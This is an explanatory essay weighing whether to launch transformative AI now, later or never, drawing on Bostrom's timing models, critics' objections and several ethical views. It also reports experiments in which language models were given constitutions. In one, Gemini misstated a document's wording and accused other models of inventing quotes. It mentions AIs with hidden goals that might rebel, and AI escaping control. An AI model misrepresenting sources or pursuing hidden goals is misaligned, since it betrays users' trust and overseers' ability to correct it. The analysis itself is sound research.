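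A third constitution left out aliens, simulations and human welfare, and kept mainly the advice to choose the policy one would want all similar agents to follow. Several models moved further towards the host under this version than under the one that described the host at length.

| Model | Change with the 90% constitution | Change with cosmic content removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +17 points | +25 points |
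| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +12 points | +26 points |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | +7 points | +20 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +3 points | +6 points |

This could mean that Gemini's answers depended on the argument about similar agents and not just on the mention of aliens. A separate test on puzzles like Newcomb's problem also suggests this, since the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro's answers 29 points towards evidential decision theory. But the answers of OLMo's instruct model moved away from evidential decision theory in that test, so its 20 points in the table may not be a response to the argument.

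A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that the 90% constitution had a rule that preventing severe suffering comes before everything else, and the third constitution did not. In one dilemma, siding with the host meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that had sided with the host without a constitution stopped doing so under the 90% version, citing its rule about suffering. One version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 argued that civilisations which tolerated torture would destroy the basis for cooperating with each other.

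The models also discussed the host among themselves. Gemini warned that if an AI is built to defer to a higher power, anyone able to impersonate that power could control the AI. In a discussion under the 10% constitution, Gemini insisted that the text expressed much more confidence in the host than it actually did. When two other models quoted the actual wording, Gemini accused them of making it up.

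These results are weak evidence about any AI, let alone a superintelligence. Language models wrote the constitutions and the dilemmas, and the dilemmas resemble stories that were probably in the tested models' training data. Nobody gave the models a scrambled constitution of the same length, which might have shown whether they were responding to the reasoning or only the tone. A text may also affect a model quite differently in its instructions than in its training. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, and even its immediate successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was less inclined to side with the host. Newer models have since replaced the other tested models as well.

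Gemini's flexibility would not necessarily reassure a host. One document moved it 17 points towards the host and another moved it 15 points away, so its final position would depend on who wrote the last document it was given.

### Could a host-friendly AI replace delay?

Bostrom notes that it may be technically easier to give an AI satiable goals, or another property the host would like, than to make it want exactly what humans want. If so, a civilisation in a hurry might launch an AI that was at least a good neighbour.

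Forethought gives some reasons to think risk aversion is an easier target. Developers can calculate which gamble a CARA agent should choose, whereas it is hard to check whether an AI has done what its instructions meant across millions of lines of code. The AI also doesn't need the right goal, as long as it wants a limited amount of whatever it wants. But developers can train AIs only on small gambles. Forethought proposes training on prizes below $1,000 and testing with prizes of up to $100,000, and acknowledges that this is still very far from a real chance to take over the world.

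A reliable method of making AI friendly would weaken the host's case for waiting. Suppose the method raised the chance of a friendly AI to 70% for a launch now and 75% for a later one. If the host valued an unfriendly AI at −1, it would accept at most a 20% risk that the delay would become permanent, whereas it would have accepted almost any risk in the earlier example. If it valued an unfriendly AI at zero, the limit would fall from 17% to 7%.

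But nobody has such a method yet, and testing one would take time. Forethought suggests using that time to pay AIs that are not yet powerful enough to be sure of winning a rebellion. Developers could pay them to reveal any hidden goals and to help align their more powerful successors. On Forethought's example figures, a risk-averse AI would cooperate for about ten cents a day. This plan needs a period in which developers hold back from building AIs that would be nearly certain to win a rebellion, because no payment would be enough for those AIs. A race would shorten or eliminate that period.

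Even a perfect method would satisfy only the cosmic host. An AI that wanted just one planet's worth of resources might leave every other civilisation alone, but it could still take Earth's resources because Earth is the nearest planet.

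## How does the answer depend on what one values?

Two people could agree on every fact about AI, aliens and the cosmic host and still disagree about whether to delay transformative AI, because they value different things. One may care about everybody who could ever live, and the other only about people alive today. Some people also think it is wrong to impose certain risks, however good the expected result.

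### Total utilitarianism

A total utilitarian wants the universe to contain as much wellbeing as possible and doesn't mind whose it is or when it occurs. A successful launch could fill galaxies with good lives for billions of years, so she cares far more about the chance of success than the launch date, as Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste*.

She wouldn't wait for ever, because a war or lasting stagnation could end the chance to launch at all. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions an earlier model by D. Binder of this trade-off. Let *P* be the probability that a launch would fail, *r* the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and *h* the yearly risk of losing the chance to launch. In another year of waiting, research turns a failure into a success with a probability of about *rP*. The civilisation loses a launch that would have succeeded with a probability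 of about *h*(1 − *P*). The two are equal, and it is time to launch, when *P* has fallen to

*h* / (*h* + *r*).

Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of failing, research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and *h* is 0.1%. She should then wait about 38 years, until the risk is just under 1%. If *h* is 1%, she should wait only 17 years and accept a risk of about 9%.

Someone who cares how well a galaxy is used, but not who uses it, would want us to wait longer if there are other civilisations, because she gains nothing from our reaching an extra galaxy that they would have used equally well. If they would recover 84% of the value after we failed to launch, but a bad AI would keep them out, her preferred delay rises from 38 years to 55. She would oppose ever launching only if others would do at least as well with the space, or if even a late launch would probably leave the universe worse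 than empty.

A total utilitarian also has an unusual idea of success. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) ask whether humans should let themselves be replaced by something superior in every morally relevant way, even if all humans would die. If she is consistent, she says yes, provided the replacements have enough wellbeing. She would lose most of her reason to wait if she became confident that an AI that escaped control would fill the galaxies with happy minds. At present, nobody can tell whether an escaped AI would create any wellbeing at all.

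### Counting only people who already exist

A person-affecting view holds that what matters is how things go for people who already exist, and that creating more happy people has no value in itself. Bostrom adopts such a view for most of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He also sets aside aliens, simulations, unusual decision theories and trade between superintelligences, because he considers these "arcane" matters important but hard to handle. The paper's conclusions therefore leave out the cosmic host.

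Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness, since about 170,000 people die every day and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within decades. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. An immediate launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

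(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

That compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, the answer depends on how fast the risk falls. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before a launch, 1 in 40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, 1 in 1,400. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

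(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

This is close to the total utilitarian's rule, but with the ordinary death rate in place of the much smaller risk of losing the chance to launch.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 80% | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years | 69% |
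| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

Long waits make sense when research moves at a moderate speed, because waiting gains little when research is very slow, and people don't need to wait long when it is very fast. Using the same figures for which a total utilitarian should wait 38 years and accept a risk below 1%, a person who counts only existing people should launch after nine years and accept a risk of 19%.

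These results change considerably under other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and research that cuts it by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because the distant centuries of extra life count for less. If life after a launch would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

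### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

Research may speed up once developers have the finished system and can test it directly. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after that point, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly from then on. The best pause lasts 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and the risk roughly halves in that time. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause lasts 6.3 years.

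If the system is still ten years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best policy in the model is to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends on the pause happening, and a civilisation without coordination may build the system quickly and then be unable to pause.

He also models safety tests that tend to detect very dangerous systems but can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing doesn't always delay the launch. In one scenario, it lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. In both, people do better by deciding based on the results than by fixing a date, as long as those in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

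People's interests differ too. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off would tend to favour launching transformative AI sooner.

Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move AI development into military programmes with less oversight. Signatories might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating, and the agencies enforcing the pause could become oppressive.

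A pause could also become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. As in his paper on the cosmic host, he worries least about a pause by a leading developer. If no developer were far enough ahead for that, the United States and China might both suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres were idle.

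### What critics on LessWrong replied

Many readers objected to the paper's person-affecting starting point. One compared it to advising somebody who doesn't want to die and doesn't care how many others he kills. This is unfair, since person-affecting views can be entirely altruistic, and some people who have devoted their lives to helping others hold them. A better objection is that existing people care about the future of humanity. An old man may want there to be people in a thousand years, and a calculation of his remaining healthy years leaves that wish out.

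Bostrom answered that the view needn't be correct to be worth studying, because it may be part of a more complicated and more plausible ethics. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people centuries away. That is true, but caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any will exist.

Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to be read as the fraction of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants.

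Bostrom replied that his simplest model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what would be acceptable, and that killing people on purpose may differ morally from letting technology advance. The critic answered that the same comparison also works against the more elaborate models. In the table above, for instance, research that cuts the risk by 10% a year leads to a launch at 19% risk, which in the model is equivalent to killing nearly one person in five. This seems a serious problem for anyone who would set policy by the calculation alone.

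Readers also disputed the facts. The models leave out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch could lead to that, the acceptable risk would be lower.

Several people also thought that medicine might defeat ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in preserving the dead would be a reason to wait longer. In the paper, he gives the example of a foreseeable breakthrough that would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, since most people now alive could expect to live that long. Of the developments that could change this view's conclusion, such a breakthrough may be the easiest for people to bring about.

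In the basic model, the recommended wait gets a year shorter with each year that passes, because that year's research lowers the risk. One reader had worried that a recommended wait of three years would still be three years a year later, and so on for ever.

Distant civilisations hardly matter on a strict person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now. If the nearest neighbours are hundreds of millions of light-years away, our probes could not harm anybody living there today unless they live for hundreds of millions of years. A person-affecting view that also counts people who will exist whatever we do would give the neighbours much more protection.

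### Suffering-focused ethics

Suffering-focused views give priority to preventing suffering, especially the worst kinds. People who hold them worry about s-risks, which *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A superintelligence could run vast numbers of miserable minds, or it could prevent others from doing so.

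People with these views don't necessarily support a pause. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *Thoughts on AI pause*, finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do good overall, and thinks most of its advocates are overconfident. They tend to assume that the future will be good if humans stay in control and bad if they don't. But humans have a long record of cruelty, and competition could cause suffering whoever is in charge. Vinding cites the researcher Brian Tomasik, who puts the chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI at only 52%.

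Suppose a future under human control would contain 10 units of suffering, and a future under an uncontrolled AI would contain 11. If a delay raises the chance of human control from 40% to 80%, expected suffering falls only from 10.6 to 10.2. A delay would achieve much more if people used it to make the worst outcomes less likely whether humans or AI ended up in control. Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, but he would rather people worked directly on preventing the worst outcomes.

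For someone who mainly wants to reduce suffering, never launching is attractive if the galaxies we left would stay empty, since empty galaxies contain no suffering. If others would settle 64% of that space, never launching would still reduce suffering as long as they caused less than about 1.6 times as much of it per galaxy as we would. If they would settle 84%, the limit falls to about 1.2. Someone with this aim who believed that aliens were much crueller than humans would therefore want us to take the space first, even though our settlement would also cause suffering.

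We have no good evidence about whether aliens are crueller than we are. The competitive pressures that Vinding fears in human futures would presumably affect them too. If we have no reason to think them worse than ourselves, never launching is the better option in this comparison, though by less than it would be in an empty universe. This ignores any suffering that a compassionate AI might relieve elsewhere, such as that of wild animals on other planets.

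### Human-centred and easily satisfied values

Some people mainly want humanity to survive and flourish, perhaps with the rest of life on Earth. These values are resource-satiable, because a few star systems could probably satisfy them almost completely.

Suppose one galaxy would satisfy 90% of what a person wants for humanity, and all 20 billion reachable galaxies would satisfy 100%. A launch with a 60% chance of winning them all, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.6 to her. An arrangement with an 80% chance of securing one galaxy is worth 0.72, so she should prefer it, although it yields less than a billionth as many galaxies on average. A total utilitarian would find that choice absurd unless someone else made good use of the other galaxies.

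A person with such values loses almost nothing if a delay lets galaxies move out of reach, and she has little reason to race neighbours for them. She could also accept never launching, if weaker AI could cure diseases and protect the Earth. She would change her mind if no such safe arrangement existed, for instance because an engineered plague would probably soon wipe out humanity unless a superintelligence prevented it.

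Baum and Owe propose dividing the cosmos. Earth and its surroundings would remain for humans and other life on Earth, while a powerful AI would turn everything else into whatever has the most moral value. The protected region could be as large as the Milky Way and still leave almost the whole accessible universe for the AI to transform. People who want to preserve life as it is and people who want to create as much value as possible would each get nearly everything they want.

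But the plan divides the universe between two human points of view. Any civilisations in the part set aside for improvement would depend on the chosen idea of value including them. The plan also needs an AI that would respect the boundary forever, so it gives no reason to launch before developers can build one.

Values that need few resources can still be demanding. A person may want only one planet for humanity and yet be horrified by slavery in a distant galaxy. William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that a near-ideal future is fragile because serious moral mistakes are easy to make, and he considers both views on which value has an upper limit and views on which it doesn't. If he is right, a hasty launch may not turn out well enough even for people who want little territory.

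### Valuing the flourishing of aliens

Nate Soares argues, in an essay that Rob Bensinger expanded and edited, that even someone who cares about alien civilisations for their own sake should not be relaxed about never launching, although the aliens could then have the space. He wants a diverse universe in which humans befriend minds very different from their own. But he ranks the possible futures by how good they would probably be, as follows, and thinks each is much worse than the one before.

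1. Humans with a superintelligence that does what they would ideally want.
2. Humans who never build superintelligence and whom nobody disturbs.
3. A random alien species with a superintelligence that serves its values.
4. A superintelligence that humans built but failed to align.

Soares expects more overlap between humans and aliens than between humans and a misaligned AI, because evolution shaped both humans and aliens. He is much less sure that unaided humans would do better than random aliens. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at only one to two or one to three, and he sees a one in four chance that his thinking about this contains huge mistakes. He guesses that an alien future would usually be better than an empty universe, and that really terrible alien futures are rare.

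Bensinger asked Soares for probabilities, which both describe as very rough. Soares thinks that if humanity could never build superintelligence, there would be a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that we would keep our part of the universe. He also guesses that about a third of technologically advanced alien species destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

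He thinks that unaided humans, if nobody disturbed us, would have about an 82% chance of achieving at least what he calls a weak utopia, a universe full of splendid but merely human civilisations. His estimates therefore imply only about a 16% chance that a humanity without superintelligence both keeps its part of the universe and makes a weak utopia of it.

Soares thinks never launching AI would be a tragedy, but launching a misaligned one would be worse. One reader objected that humans might have hundreds of millions of years before meeting anyone, enough time to reach the limits of technology without AI. Bensinger replied that minds like ours would reach the limit of what they could understand long before the limit of what is possible. But he agreed that pausing for 500 years would lose almost none of the resources within reach, so the two disagreed only about a permanent pause.

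The ranking depends on whose standards one uses. Soares says that caring about all kinds of minds is a human value, which aliens may or may not share. He adds that this value doesn't require treating every way of using a galaxy as equally good. He would be glad to meet aliens even though it would leave humanity with fewer stars, but if we had three times as many stars as they did, he wouldn't give them a third of ours to make the numbers equal.

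A person who thought alien lives were as valuable as human ones would care much less about who settled a galaxy. She would have less reason to fear never launching, and more reason than Soares to fear an AI that destroyed the aliens. She would change her mind if she learned that most aliens were unconscious or cruel. Learning that they were unconscious would matter less to Soares, who already finds it plausible that most alien species are unconscious. He suspects that humanity might still much prefer a universe with such creatures to an empty one.

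### Duties and consent

The views above judge a launch by its likely results. Many people also think it can be wrong to endanger others without their consent, even if they would probably benefit. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines riding in a taxi with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree, and jumping without asking would be worse than reckless.

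The benefit is absurdly small in the taxi example and enormous in Bostrom's surgery example, but patients choose whether to have surgery. One critic on LessWrong pointed out that Bostrom's comparison leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everybody's years of life. Some people would want the operation and others wouldn't, but all of them would undergo it. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

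Such a majority would settle the matter at most for people now living on Earth, since nobody can ask the inhabitants of other galaxies or anyone not yet born. Even on Earth it would not settle the matter completely, because a minority would still face a danger it had rejected.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent can't always be wrong. Most of us accept that airliners fly over the houses of people whom nobody consulted, because the danger to each household is tiny, the residents can fly too, and the airline must pay for any damage. An uncontrolled launch meets none of these conditions for a distant civilisation. That civilisation could lose everything and might gain nothing, and nobody would be left to pay compensation. It may one day expose us to the same danger, but that would excuse us only if it would accept this exchange of risks.

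Delaying also affects people who haven't agreed to it, including those who die while waiting for a cure. Anyone who thinks that failing to help is as bad as doing harm will conclude that consent can't decide the question, because no option has everyone's consent. Most people who take duties seriously think that doing harm is worse. They would not allow a surgeon to endanger one patient without permission to save another, even though the second patient never agreed to die.

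On this view, launching now is wrong, never launching is permissible, and a delay is right if it leads to a launch that people on Earth have agreed to and that exposes others to very little danger. The verdict would be less strict if there were good evidence that nobody else lived within reach, or if developers could show that their AI would stay out of inhabited regions.

### Does waiting help a civilisation find out what is right?

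A civilisation could also use a delay to work out which values to have, and what it can hope to learn depends on what morality is.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks. If so, a hasty launch might build a moral mistake into the future of billions of galaxies, and a delay gives people time to find the mistake. But a superintelligence might find it faster. One philosopher has argued against Bostrom that developers couldn't give a superintelligence a complicated final goal in advance. It would have to learn its goals by reasoning about them, and that reasoning could include ethics. A realist who accepts this argument has less reason to fear an early launch. However, an AI could discover what is right and still have no motivation to do it.

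Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values. Soares takes this position in his essay, saying that a utility function found written in the stars would not by itself give us a reason to follow it. An anti-realist can still want to wait, because people often misjudge what they would want if they were better informed. But a long delay could also change people's values in ways they would now reject, for example under a government that censored dissent. An anti-realist can't assume that these later values would be closer to the truth.

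Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends an approach that both could accept. People would keep a wide range of futures possible and improve how they reflect and make decisions together, rather than choose an ideal society now. Forethought also describes ways a society might reach a near-best future even if few possible futures are that good. The whole society might come to hold the right moral view and act on it, or a minority might hold it and get most of what it wants by bargaining with the rest.

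None of this happens merely because time passes. A civilisation might learn nothing about ethics in ten years if its developers kept racing and its citizens kept shouting at each other.

The dispute also affects what we should expect of other civilisations. If there are moral truths and advanced civilisations tend to discover and obey them, our neighbours will probably use the galaxies about as well as we would. In the earlier example, launching now has a 40% chance of going well and launching later has an 80% chance. If such neighbours would settle 64% of our region, delaying would be better than launching now even if the delay were certain to become permanent.

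If values depend on each species' history, the neighbours might produce very little that we care about. If their use of the region were worth only 0.05 to us, we should prefer delay only if the risk of it becoming permanent were below 53%. A realist who expects civilisations to converge should therefore be more willing to delay than an anti-realist who doesn't.

### The verdicts side by side

These verdicts assume that a launch now would be risky and that waiting would make it noticeably safer.

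| View | Launch now | Delay | Never launch | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Bad | Best, even for decades | Very bad, unless others use the space well | A high risk of permanent stagnation; evidence that uncontrolled AI would create wellbeing |
| Only existing people count | Often good | Best if short and late | Very bad | A cure for ageing without superintelligence |
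| Suffering-focused | Bad | Slightly better, if people use the time well | Perhaps best | Evidence that others would cause more suffering than we would |
| Human-centred, easily satisfied | Bad | Good | Tolerable | A danger that only superintelligence could avert |
| Alien flourishing matters | Very bad | Best | Bad for Soares, milder if alien lives count equally | Learning that most aliens are cruel, or unconscious if only conscious lives count |
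| Duties and consent | Wrong | Right, if it leads to agreement and low risk | Permissible | Proof that nobody else is within reach |
| Moral realism | Bad, unless AI would find and obey the truth | Good, if people reflect | Less bad if civilisations converge | Evidence about whether intelligent beings come to agree |
| Moral anti-realism | Bad | Good, if values don't drift | Worse, since others may share little with us | Evidence that aliens value similar things |

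The view that counts existing people is the only one that often favours launching now, and even that view recommends a pause in many cases. But the agreement on delay comes partly from the assumptions above the table. If waiting didn't make a launch any safer, a total utilitarian would want to launch now and a suffering-focused person would probably want never to launch.

### Deciding without knowing which view is right

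Few people are certain of any of these views. The simplest policy is to act on the one you find most likely, but if you have only 40% confidence in it, you would be ignoring the views that share the other 60%.

The most obvious alternative is to treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. You would multiply how much is at stake under each view by how likely you think the view is, and choose the option with the highest total. One view can then easily determine the choice. Suppose launching now instead of later would save a billion existing people but add 10 percentage points to the risk of losing a future with 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Only total utilitarianism counts that loss, which comes to 10<sup>29</sup> lives on average. It would determine the choice for anyone who gave it a probability above about one in 10<sup>20</sup>.

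It seems wrong for a view you almost certainly reject to decide the answer just because its numbers are larger. By the same reasoning, an even less likely view with still larger numbers could outweigh it, such as one on which pleasing a cosmic host brings infinite rewards. As with the wager between decision theories, there is also no common unit for comparing total utilitarianism with a duty to obtain consent.

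One way to limit the problem is to score each view's best option 1 and its worst 0, so that no view gets more influence because it implies higher stakes. The scores and weights below are invented, and the delay is a few years.

| View | Weight | Launch now | Delay | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only existing people count | 40% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total utilitarianism | 30% | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
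| Duties and consent | 20% | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Suffering-focused | 10% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.49** | **0.79** | **0.30** |

Delay wins even though it is the best option only under total utilitarianism, because it is nearly as good as the best option under two of the other views. Launching now would come out ahead only if a person were more than 76% confident that only existing people count, assuming the remaining views kept their relative weights.

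This method is also flawed, because the scores depend on which options are on the list. Adding a monstrous option, such as deliberately building an AI to torture people, would push the scores of all the ordinary options close to 1 for some views, so those views would have little influence over the choice between the ordinary options. The method also ignores stakes, though most people think they should matter somewhat.

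Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and to do what the delegates would agree on after bargaining. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom described the view that counts only existing people as a possible caucus in such a parliament. A reader suggested that this view might have displaced the others in his paper.

Bargaining can produce better options than any on the original list. For example, the delegates for existing people might accept a longer delay if governments spent heavily on treatments for ageing, since fewer of the people they represent would die waiting. The total utilitarians would get a safer launch and give up little, and those who care about consent would have more time to obtain it.

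The delegates would still have to agree on how long to delay. If the risk starts at 50%, research cuts it by a tenth a year and nobody has yet slowed ageing, the delegates for existing people would want to launch after about nine years, and the total utilitarians after 38.
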